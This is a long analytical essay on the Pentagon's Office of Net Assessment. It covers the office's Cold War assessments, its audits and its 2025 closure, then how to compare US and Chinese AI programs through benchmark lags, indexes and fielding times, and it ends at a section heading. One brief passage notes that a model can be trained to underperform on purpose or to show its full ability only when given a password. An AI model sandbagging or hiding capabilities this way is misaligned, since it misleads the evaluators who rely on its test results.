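Pressure can frighten a rival as well as cost it money. An assessment that corrects an exaggerated estimate of the rival's strength may also show officials where the rival is most vulnerable. Carter's 1980 nuclear targeting directive, PD-59, is a possible example. It was meant partly to deter Soviet leaders by threatening what they valued most, including their control of the country. According to Hines, Soviet officials saw it as a plan for a surprise attack to kill the leadership. If Watts was right that the office's assessments contributed to the directive, then the office's work on deterrence also helped alarm Soviet officials.

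The most serious alarm may have come in 1983. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been watching for signs of a nuclear attack since 1981 in an operation called RIaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack." In March 1983 Reagan announced his missile defense program. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and later that month the first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later reported that Moscow had been genuinely afraid of an attack.

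Two of the men Hines and colleagues interviewed gave very different accounts. Akhromeev, who had been a deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, called Gordievsky's story a self-serving falsification. He said the General Staff would not have told a KGB officer its secrets and had not considered war imminent. Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, remembered long hours and could not recall a more tense period since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

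Neither account is conclusive. Akhromeev had reason to discredit a defector and to present the General Staff as calm. Hines had described the reported fear of an American attack to Batenin before asking him about it, which may have influenced the answer. The accounts are also partly compatible, because officers can work long hours in a tense year without expecting imminent war, and Batenin did not say that he had expected an attack.

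American officials disagreed as well. In a May 1984 estimate, intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had proposed the Team B exercise, called that conclusion overconfident and thought the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Historians still dispute how far the alarm spread beyond the KGB. The evidence of real fear in parts of the Soviet government is stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders came close to launching their missiles.

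The scare shows that an analyst who recommends a weapon because Moscow will fear it should also estimate how that fear would affect Soviet behavior in a crisis. An essay in the CIA's retrospective on its Soviet analysis argues that American assessments, and the policies based on them, influenced the threat they were assessing. The scare cannot be used to judge competitive strategies, which became policy three years later, and nobody has shown that the office recommended the exercise or the missile deployments.

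Getting such an estimate to the people in charge would have been difficult. Hines recalled that analysts expected the first Reagan administration not to welcome findings about Soviet worries about how accurate and close American missiles were. People wrote such assessments anyway, he said, but few reached the White House, especially from the Defense Department.

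## The office's independence, secrecy and closure

An unwelcome finding reaches a president or defense secretary only if its author can bypass officials who would rather not forward it. The Eisenhower administration had a committee of the agencies concerned compare American and Soviet strength. After a long quarrel, the Nixon administration gave the job to a very small office that worked for the secretary of defense.

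### The committee that came first

Eisenhower's committee was the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, whose January 1956 report had alarmed him. The National Security Council set up the subcommittee's predecessor in June 1954 to estimate how much damage a Soviet attack could do to the United States, and reorganized it as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee in February 1955. The CIA knew about Soviet forces and the military knew about American ones, and officials had argued since 1952 over who should combine this information. As a compromise, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff led the subcommittee, the CIA director and the heads of civil defense and mobilization served with him, and a general directed a separate staff.

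The committee could give a president bad news, as it did in September 1963, when its director, the Air Force general Leon Johnson, told President Kennedy that the United States would suffer unacceptable losses even if it struck the Soviet Union first. But the committee depended on its members' support. McNamara advised President Lyndon Johnson to end it, arguing that studies inside the Pentagon had overtaken its work, and the president did so in March 1965. The Pentagon's studies covered more ground, but in them the department was evaluating its own forces and budgets.

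### Whose idea it was

The idea of a permanent group came back within a few years. In 1968 the president's outside intelligence advisers pressed the Pentagon for better comparisons of the two sides. In 1970 a panel reviewing the Defense Department recommended a net assessment group that would report directly to the secretary, and the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau sent Kissinger his own proposal. By April 1972 the CIA had written a net assessment of North and South Vietnamese forces.

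The political scientist Niccolò Petrelli, who traced these proposals through several archives, concluded in 2021 that Marshall did not invent the method. In his account, officials first asked for such comparisons, analysts in different agencies then tried ways of making them, and finally somebody combined the results. Marshall mainly did the combining, which Petrelli considered pivotal. This account is more convincing than the one in which a single strategist thought of everything, since Eisenhower's committee was already netting one side against the other when Marshall was a young analyst at RAND. It also means that the method could have been housed elsewhere.

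### A year and a half of stalling

On November 5, 1971, Nixon ordered a reorganization of foreign intelligence that included creating a Net Assessment Group on the National Security Council staff. Marshall soon became its head. By December 6, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had issued his own directive for a director of net assessment, so for a time two efforts competed, and only Laird's had the Pentagon's data.

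On August 1, 1972, Marshall's group proposed a study of how efficiently the American and Soviet military establishments used their resources. Laird objected to having several departments work on it together, and to starting before anyone understood the methods. The second objection was reasonable, and Marshall shared it. In October Kissinger agreed to begin with a short study of what net assessment was, but wanted to wait until after the presidential election. In November the group sent him the order again, to be issued after a committee meeting, but the meeting was canceled.

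Laird left office in January 1973. On March 7 Marshall gave Kissinger five options, from ordering four full studies at once to giving up. He recommended an informal agreement with the new secretary, Elliot Richardson, to start with one study. Another option was to have a group of departments meet to discuss method. Marshall had little hope for this and called it "a ploy" to draw the main agencies in before anyone gave them real work. Kissinger nevertheless chose almost exactly that option on March 29. National Security Study Memorandum 178 told State, Defense and the CIA to define the process, discuss methods and agree on procedures by May 15, with Marshall as chairman. Also on March 29, Marshall warned Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, against letting the agencies negotiate a fixed list of subjects.

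The March memorandum also described the problems with doing the work inside the White House. The staff was too small and could not pay for large outside studies. It would spend much of its effort "badgering" the CIA for information. Agencies that had taken no part in a study could dispute its conclusions. Marshall also criticized the Pentagon, saying the effort that served Laird directly had "never really produced anything," though he was describing a competitor.

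Schlesinger became defense secretary that summer and brought Marshall over in October, though the Department of Defense (2026), in its historians' list of key officials, dates Marshall's tenure from November 16. Responsibility for the national program also moved to the Pentagon. Marshall now had a research budget and a secretary who wanted his work, and he no longer had to seek the Defense Department's permission as an outsider.

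### Five protections and what they cost

The office stayed small, with about a dozen civilians and officers when it closed, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). An office of that size runs no weapons program, and its budget is too small to give it a reason to exaggerate threats. It also has few people who can check calculations on subjects as different as submarines and Soviet prices. Most of its staff had learned the work from one man, who stayed for 41 years.

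Direct access to the secretary let Marshall criticize a service without its consent. It also made the office's influence depend on the secretary's interest, which gave the director some reason to study what already worried the secretary. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s, during his second term as secretary, when he wanted faster forces with precision weapons. Other secretaries had less use for the office. William Cohen planned in 1997 to move it to the National Defense University, but dropped the plan after its admirers protested. In 2013 Chuck Hagel announced that it would report to the under secretary for policy. Ashton Carter appointed James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, to succeed Marshall in 2015. The choice reflected Carter's interest in near-term threats as well as distant ones, according to a Washington Post report cited in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth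 ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*.

Many assessments had very few readers. Eliot Cohen wrote in 2019, in a passage the Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes, that some "went to only one or two consumers." A service chief may be more willing to reveal that his ships are not ready if the result will not turn up at a budget hearing. But each additional reader is another chance to notice a mistake. If every well-informed reader has a 10 percent chance of spotting a given error, and they read independently, the chance that at least one of n readers spots it is

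1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each reader independently has a 10 percent chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one catches it is 19 percent with two readers and 88 percent with twenty. Readers trained in the same way tend to miss the same things, so 88 percent would be too high for a circle as close as Marshall's. RAND's overestimate of the Soviet bombers had gone uncorrected for a similar reason.

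Unlike the drafters of a National Intelligence Estimate, the office did not have to agree its text with other agencies, and this was probably its most valuable freedom. The DIA and the armed services had kept a comparison with NATO out of the 1979 Estimate on Europe, but they could not veto what Marshall wrote. However, the office also gave up the dissenting footnote, which shows every reader of an Estimate where the agencies disagree. Readers of Marshall's assessments could learn of a disagreement only if he chose to include it.

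The office could pay for outside research, which the White House staff had been unable to do on any scale. The money bought work that no intelligence agency was likely to produce, such as Hines's interviews with Soviet generals. It also created a group of scholars and companies that hoped for more contracts and were among the few outsiders able to judge the office's work.

### Who could catch it in an error?

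The secretary of defense could in principle check the office's assessments, but he usually had no competing assessment to compare them with. The services had the data and a motive to challenge them, though a Navy objection to a paper that criticized the Navy would not have been very persuasive. Historians and former rivals eventually supplied some answers about the Soviet Union, ten or twenty years too late to change a decision.

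Congress's scrutiny of the office focused mainly on its contracts. In January 2019, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, began asking about payments to Stefan Halper, a professor who had written studies for the office. Halper had also secretly recorded members of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as an FBI informant. Grassley asked the Pentagon's inspector general whether the contracts had supported partisan activity. That July he received an audit summary covering Halper's contracts from 2012 to 2018. Grassley (2019) reported that the summary described poor management, and he called the office's controls over its contract money "weak or non-existent."

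The Washington Times (2020) reported that Halper had not documented conversations with the experts named in his proposal, and that the office had never asked him to. Baker told Grassley that the studies were "high quality." Grassley (2020) complained in December that the office had still not produced all the records he had requested. The inspector general then examined 20 of the office's contracts. According to Grassley's account in the Congressional Record (2022), the inspector general found in January 2022 that the files were incomplete and that the office's staff had improperly acted as the contracting officer's representative on all 20 contracts. That role includes checking that the government gets what it paid for.

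The inspector general was looking for missing paperwork rather than mistaken forecasts, so none of this shows that an assessment was wrong. Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, came closer to challenging the quality of the work itself. In a September 2016 email to Baker, quoted by Fox News, he wrote that people called the contractors' studies "derivative" and "college-level," and that one had been "literally cut and pasted from a World Bank report." Lovinger was in conflict with his superiors and was partly passing on what others had said, but the claim about copying is specific, and the office, as the customer, was supposed to notice such problems.

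Grassley also said that Baker had testified at an administrative hearing that the office had not done a net assessment since 2007. In a Senate speech that July, *Office of Net Assessment* (2020), Grassley described the office's job as producing one every year. The directive that the Pentagon's historians summarize tells the director to "develop and coordinate" net assessments but does not mention a yearly one. Baker may also have meant only the long, formal kind of assessment. But a gap of that length would cover Marshall's last seven years as well as Baker's time. If an office sponsors war games and essays about a rival without comparing the rival's forces with its own country's, it offers no special protection against a worst-case estimate.

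In 2020, Grassley proposed capping the office's budget at $10 million a year and having Congress's auditors examine how effective the office was. Such a review would have been more useful than another audit of invoices, because it could have checked a sample of old assessments the way Wohlstetter checked the Pentagon's missile forecasts.

### China

After the Soviet collapse, the office focused increasingly on China. Around the time Marshall retired, the political scientist Michael Desch and the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis charged that the office had a history of exaggerating dangers, including the danger from China, and that secrecy and loyal friends had shielded it from scrutiny. Desch made his case in "Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall" and Lewis in "Yoda Has Left the Building." Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, responded with "An Uncivil Treatment of a Civil Servant."

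The office's defenders mainly argue that it foresaw China's military challenge. Shortly after the closure order, Krepinevich, who had written the office's best-known assessment, argued in an article published by CNAS (2025) that the office's findings had anticipated the challenge "by several decades." CNAS is one of many Washington think tanks that employ former defense officials. Krepinevich added that the office's analysis was often contrarian. That is true of its 1974 comments on the Navy's paper and its later work on missiles that could keep American aircraft carriers away from China's coast. But a finding that offends a service can also be alarming, since telling the Navy that its carriers are vulnerable makes China look stronger.

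As stated, the claim is also hard to test. China's economy grew by around 10 percent a year for much of the 1990s and 2000s, and a country that gets richer that fast usually buys more weapons. Predicting a stronger Chinese military required no special method, though expecting a hostile one went against the common hope that trade would bring China and the United States closer.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton made a more specific claim in a study of Asian energy it wrote for the office. It said that China was building a "string of pearls," a chain of ports and military ties along the sea route from the Middle East, partly to protect its oil supply and partly for broader military purposes. The press described the study in January 2005. Because the study named places, readers can check the claim against later events.

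| Place | What the study described | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gwadar, Pakistan | A naval base under construction | A Chinese company took over the commercial port in 2013, but nobody has confirmed a Chinese base |
| Chittagong, Bangladesh | A container port, with China seeking wider naval access | Bangladesh bought two Chinese submarines; China has no known base |
| Burma | Naval bases and listening posts with Chinese backing | India's navy chief said later in 2005 that the best-known listening post did not exist |
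| Cambodia | Military training and a rail link to the coast | China paid to expand the Ream naval base, where a joint center opened in 2025 |
| Thailand | A possible $20 billion canal | Nobody has built it |

China did want places abroad for its navy to use. It opened its first overseas base in 2017, in Djibouti, which was not among the pearls. Of the five places in the table, only Cambodia now looks much like a Chinese naval foothold, and that took twenty years. The study was right about the direction in which China was moving, but an official who planned in 2005 for a working chain of Chinese bases across the Indian Ocean would have been preparing for a worst case.

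This is one study by a contractor, and the office may have thought less of it than the newspapers did. The evidence behind it may also have been reasonable in 2005. The clearer problem is how people used it. The phrase spread quickly through speeches and articles about China, while the report, with whatever doubts it contained, stayed inside the government.

The office also championed a prescription for fighting China, called Air-Sea Battle. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, it would open with a "blinding campaign" in which stealthy bombers and submarines destroyed China's long-range radars, before a larger naval assault. The plan could be dangerous in a crisis, because a Chinese commander who expects to lose his radars in the first hours has a reason to fire his missiles before that happens. Having promoted the plan, the office was badly placed to assess how much it frightened China.

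Other critics faulted the office for neglecting the wars the Pentagon was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because thousands of people were working on those wars and a dozen more would hardly have mattered.

### The order of March 13

On February 7, 2025, Senator Grassley wrote to Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary. *Grassley Digs into Waste, Fraud and Abuse*, from the senator's office, says he asked how many formal net assessments the office had completed since 2007 and whether it was still necessary. On March 13, Hegseth signed a memorandum "disestablishing" the office. According to Breaking Defense, which obtained the text, the office's civilians were to move to other posts in the department and its officers to return to their services. The Pentagon would end the office's contracts. The deputy secretary had 30 days to propose how to rebuild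 the office to fit Hegseth's priorities.

The plan always included rebuilding the office. Bertuca (2025) reported that evening, in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the office would return "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities." Parnell did not explain how its mission would change. Grassley called the old office "wasteful and ineffective." Jack Reed, a Democratic senator, thought closing it was shortsighted, and Mahnken pointed out that the country was giving up an office made for long rivalries just as it had entered another.

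The official reason for the closure was better use of resources. But the office cost between $10 million and $20 million a year, at most about 0.002 percent of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget, so saving money explains little. Politics probably played a part. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from an international studies school in Singapore, notes that on March 14 a Defense Department account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax," a reference to Halper. As far as the published audits show, his work as an FBI informant was separate from his studies for the office, but the contracts let the office's enemies link the two. The office's poor record-keeping, which had seemed a minor fault, left it unable to show exactly what it had paid him for.

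RSIS also warned that the closure could significantly shift the military balance toward China. That is a large effect to expect from losing a dozen people, and a commentary on net assessment should have considered what else the Pentagon had. Other analysts there and in the intelligence agencies continued to study China. The main thing they lacked was permission to judge American forces in the same paper without clearing it first.

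Hegseth could do all this with a memorandum. The Pentagon's historians record that he abolished the office and the director's post "by administrative action." The office's independence had come from the support of the secretary of defense since Schlesinger brought Marshall in. Its defenders had helped save it in 1997, but this time their articles appeared after the staff had received their orders.

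### What is left

On October 24, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, with a smaller budget. The report came about six months after the rebuilding plan was due.

The official record for 2026 does not fit well with a full restoration. The historians' list of key officials, current to August, puts the director of net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions." It names Baker as the last director, with his tenure ending on March 13, 2025, and mentions no successor or revival. The historians may not have caught up, but the same list includes a memorandum of October 16, 2025, that demoted the Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties official, so they were following changes of this sort in the month the Post's report appeared. More likely, the office exists again at a lower level, under a head who no longer counts as one of the secretary's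 principal advisers. The list does not claim to be comprehensive, so it could omit a smaller office.

The name of the office's head, the size of its staff and the amount of its reduced budget do not appear to be public as of October 2026. If the office now reports through an under secretary, an official with his own policies to defend will read its assessments before the secretary does. Marshall had experienced a similar arrangement during the winter of 1972.

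## Comparing rival AI programs

If the restored office has compared American and Chinese AI, it has not published the result. Outsiders can attempt parts of the comparison, and in one respect they have better evidence than Cold War analysts did. Chinese companies offer many of their best systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and test, whereas American analysts could not order a Soviet missile to test. Outsiders know much less about how either country's armed forces use AI.

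### What each layer shows

An AI program has several layers, and a lead in one may not carry over to the next. The quality of the evidence also varies:

| Layer | What people can observe | Who can observe it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | Chip sales, factory output, large data centers | Chip companies, customs and intelligence agencies, satellite firms | Smuggled, rented and idle chips |
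| Power | Electricity output, new grid connections | Utilities, statistics offices | National totals include power that never reaches a data center |
| Talent | Publications, employers, moves abroad | Anyone with public records | People on secret projects may stop publishing |
| Models | Test scores | Government institutes, companies, universities | Unreleased models, tests that are too easy |
| Military and commercial use | Contracts, exercises, downloads | Defense officials, hosting companies, intelligence agencies | Plans mistaken for working systems |
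| Security | Disclosed thefts and accidents | Mostly the laboratories themselves | Thefts that nobody noticed |

Compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models, is probably the clearest American advantage. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the policy research institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory are the main limit on Chinese AI and that China is far behind in both.

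The size of the gap is harder to establish. An analyst might estimate China's AI computing power by multiplying the number of chips in the country by the performance of each, the share in working use and the share devoted to AI. If each of these four figures is set 25 percent above its central estimate, the result is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4 times the central estimate. Cautious assumptions compounded in the same way in estimates of Soviet missiles. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list what an American government would need to find out, including how many chips Chinese factories make and how many are smuggled in. They also ask whether monitoring a nearby power grid could reveal a training run. They want to measure the American lead even though they think racing to keep it is too dangerous.

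China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people often cite this as an advantage in AI. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that electricity is of little use without good chips. Qian also notes that China has less electricity per person, but this argument is weaker, since a government can send power to data centers regardless of how much households use.

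The evidence on talent favors the United States, but it has gaps. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, but this sample leaves out everyone who trained in China and stayed there. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Qian also notes that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese AI companies, had a twentieth as many staff as the American company Anthropic. The smaller staff could reflect weakness or efficiency.

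Use is the hardest layer to judge. The technology analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government, rather than to build artificial general intelligence. The military and security agencies have long wanted AI too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than raw capability, partly because of the constraints they face. If so, the gap between Chinese models and the best American model measures progress in a race that Beijing cares about less than Washington does.

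The most specific public judgment on military use comes from the CNAS report *Red Lines*. According to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation, CNAS found that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely. An official who quotes only the first finding would miss the difference between what a model can do and what an army has, and would be making the mistake Qian complains about, treating ambitions and resources as working capabilities.

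### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The capability lag is the time one side's AI models take to reach a level the other side's models have already reached. Testers usually measure this lag by finding the older American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the months between their release dates.

In one of the best-known estimates, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, as of May 2026. This is a gap between types of model and not a measure of China's lag, although many leading open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. A strong new open model from an American company would shrink the gap without any change in China. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made the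 same kind of comparison and gave a range of four to eight months, based on other organizations' data.

The institute later ran its own tests, but only of cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute warned against applying the result beyond cyber and thought its setup slightly underestimated the open models.

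The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier on cyber tasks.

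The tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the lag of a single model depends on who measures it and how:

| Tester | Tests | Lag behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | A simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

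DeepSeek had reason to pick benchmarks that made its models look good, and it may also have trained them on material resembling the public benchmarks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained their models on.

### What the test scores mean

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

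p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the DeepSeek comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The American model's odds on any given task are therefore better by a factor of

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

The effect of this factor depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek's model solves 95 percent of the tasks on an easy test, GPT-5.5 should solve about 99.6 percent, a gap that looks trivial. On a hard test where DeepSeek's model solves 10 percent, GPT-5.5 should solve about 61 percent.

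There is good reason to distrust gaps expressed as percentages, because they depend on which tests are chosen. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from October, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In CAISI's own tests, the two models were only 2 points apart on average in mathematics, where both scored above 95 percent, but about 35 points apart on the cyber, abstract reasoning and private software tests. A state newspaper could have used these results to claim a small gap, and a hawkish American official could have used them to claim a large one.

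A lag measured in months can mislead too, because progress is uneven, and a rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, from August 2025. The best American score in CAISI's table rose by about 200 points in the six months after GPT-5, then by another 260 in roughly the next two months. At the earlier pace, an eight-month lag would have amounted to about 265 points instead of 460.

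### Objections to the official tests

CAISI's published error margins would move the factor of 14 only to between about 11 and 18. Most of the doubt is about things those margins don't cover.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own unreleased software test. CAISI's result is probably more reliable because developers cannot train on a secret test, but outsiders cannot fully check what the test contains. The instructions given to a model also affect its scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

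CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards for its capability tests, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This makes sense for estimating what the American government or a laboratory could do with the models, but it overstates what an ordinary customer gets, since the public versions keep those safeguards on.

CAISI's independence is also a concern, because it belongs to one of the two competing governments. In its first report on DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI announced "shortcomings and risks." It listed low adoption among the ways DeepSeek trailed American companies, but also warned that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models. Both statements can be true, but a reader might reasonably suspect that CAISI would have counted either low or high use against the company. The later reports are more even-handed. CAISI (2025) said that Kimi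 K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, showed the growing depth of China's AI sector. In 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Barnett and Scher raise the more basic problem that nobody knows how to prove a model can do no more than it has shown. A developer can train a model to do badly on purpose, or to show its full ability only to someone who has a password. A poor score from a rival's model is therefore weaker evidence of its ability than a good score. Comparing release dates can also understate China's lag. If American companies keep finished models to themselves for three months longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is three months longer than the published one.

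### The summer of Kimi K3

Moonshot released another model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that within hours it led a popular ranking of coding ability, the first Chinese model to do so. Four days after the release, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) described analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks." One executive, extrapolating from only two data points, told NDTV that the lag had fallen from ten months to four and would soon disappear.

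The official results came out on July 23. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models scored 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The two institutes called their results preliminary and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on that one benchmark.

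By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on a general ranking of model intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models. In November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might lag by up to nine months, and named export controls and a crackdown on copying among the causes.

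CNAS's range of 3 to 12 months is probably the fairest summary of the published estimates. An official who quoted only the coding ranking in July would have overstated the threat, as the cyber results later showed, but the cyber results alone would not have shown that many companies wanted to use the model.

### Two indexes

Other researchers combine all the layers into one score. In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) gave the United States 68.1 points and China 59.4. The points below are already weighted.

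| Dimension | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 |

About two-fifths of the American lead comes from policy and governance, where the United States gets credit for its growing number of federal and state actions on AI legislation. A company that wants to build models quickly may see those laws as a handicap. China leads in social impact, which mostly means how widely people accept and use AI. The weights matter as much here as they did in scoring tanks and rifles. If social impact counted for 31 percent instead of 10, with the other weights shrinking in proportion, the two countries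 would tie.

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, handle this better by letting users set the weights. Their tool covers 36 countries and 42 indicators. With the default weights, the United States ranks first by a wide margin and China ranks second. They also repeat earlier researchers' warnings that composite scores can oversimplify.

Both indexes are inventories, like the count of 231 Soviet submarines. They add up each country's strengths as if the other country did not exist, a larger problem that adjustable weights do not solve. If an American laboratory builds a better model and a Chinese one copies it, the American score should rise by less than the index shows, or the Chinese score should rise too. Chip factories in Taiwan matter to both countries, but how much they help China depends on American export rules.

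### From a finished model to one in use

The lag between two rivals' AI models can give the wrong idea of which military is ahead. In a hypothetical case, Blue finishes a model at month 0 and Red finishes an equally good one at month 4. Red's armed forces need 3 months to put a finished model into service, while Blue's need 12 because of slower purchasing and longer testing. Red's soldiers therefore get the capability at month 7, 5 months before Blue's.

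In general, Red's lead in fielded systems is

F_Blue − (lag + F_Red),

where F is each side's fielding time. A negative result means that Blue leads.

| Case | Lag | Red's fielding time | Blue's fielding time | Ahead in fielded systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 12 | Red, by 5 months |
| Fielding times reversed | 4 | 12 | 3 | Blue, by 13 months |
| Both sides field quickly | 4 | 3 | 3 | Blue, by 4 months |
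| Longer lag | 9 | 3 | 12 | Neither |
| Blue halves its fielding time | 4 | 3 | 6 | Blue, by 1 month |

An official who reads only the lag will report that Blue is 4 months ahead in every row but the fourth. In the original case, Red is actually ahead. When the fielding times are reversed, Blue leads by 13 months, so the official understates its lead by 9 months and may ask for a crash program that Blue does not need. Reading only Red's fielding time is also misleading, because three months sounds alarming even though Red is still behind if Blue is just as quick.

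The example also shows that Blue has two ways to catch up. Lengthening Red's lag from 4 months to 9 has the same effect as cutting Blue's own fielding time from 12 months to 7. Debates in Washington about chips and copying concern the first option. The second might be cheaper, though Blue could regret it if it saved the time by cutting testing.

A real assessment would need separate figures for each use, since an army can adopt a model for translation long before it trusts one to choose targets. It would also need to cover how many copies each side can run, which depends on compute, and whether the quickly fielded system works. Public sources give lags for several Chinese models but no comparable fielding times for either military. CNAS's finding that China has not widely deployed its models is a reason to doubt that the original case describes China today, but it does not establish the reversed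 case, because Blue's fielding time is missing.

### Copying, theft and export controls

The formula treats the lag as fixed, but each side's actions change it. Red could close it fastest by stealing the weights of Blue's finished model. If Red did this on the day Blue finished, the lag would fall to zero and Red would field the model 9 months before Blue. In 2025 Barnett and Scher wrote that the secrets behind American training methods, and possibly the weights too, were poorly secured. But a thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, and would not automatically know how to build the next one.

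A slower method is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had used distillation aggressively to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depended on such copying, and that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

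The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyber attacks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to train on. But it remains a guess, since a shortage of compute or specialized training data could have had the same effect.

If the copying is extensive, it changes the debate about slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, who quotes him, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. The answer depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from America.

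Suppose that Blue and Red each gain 10 points of capability a month, that Red is 40 points behind, and that 4 of Red's 10 points come from copying Blue. Blue then pauses for a year. Red can keep copying Blue's existing models until it draws level after 4 months. It then has nothing left to copy and gains only 6 points a month, so it ends the year 48 points ahead. A forecast that ignores Red's dependence on Blue would have Red gaining 10 points a month all year and finishing 80 points ahead. Red overtakes Blue in both cases, but the forecast exaggerates its lead by two-thirds. The 4-point figure is invented, and outsiders do not know what share of a real rival's progress comes from copying.

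Export controls restrict access to compute, and people have drawn opposite conclusions about their effectiveness within a few months. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* reported that analysts saw the model as evidence of the limits of chip controls. By November, Ahmed was listing those controls among the reasons Chinese laboratories might fall behind. A single model is weak evidence for either view because nobody can observe how good it would have been with more chips.

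The controls may also have side effects. Barnett and Scher mention that scarcity could push Chinese developers to find more efficient methods and encourage China to build its own chip industry. In the fielding example, suppose the controls lengthen Red's lag from 4 months to 6, but push its companies toward small, cheap models that the army can field in 1 month instead of 3. Red's soldiers then get each new capability after 7 months, just as before. Analysts who measured only the lag would judge the controls a success.

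### Open models on both sides

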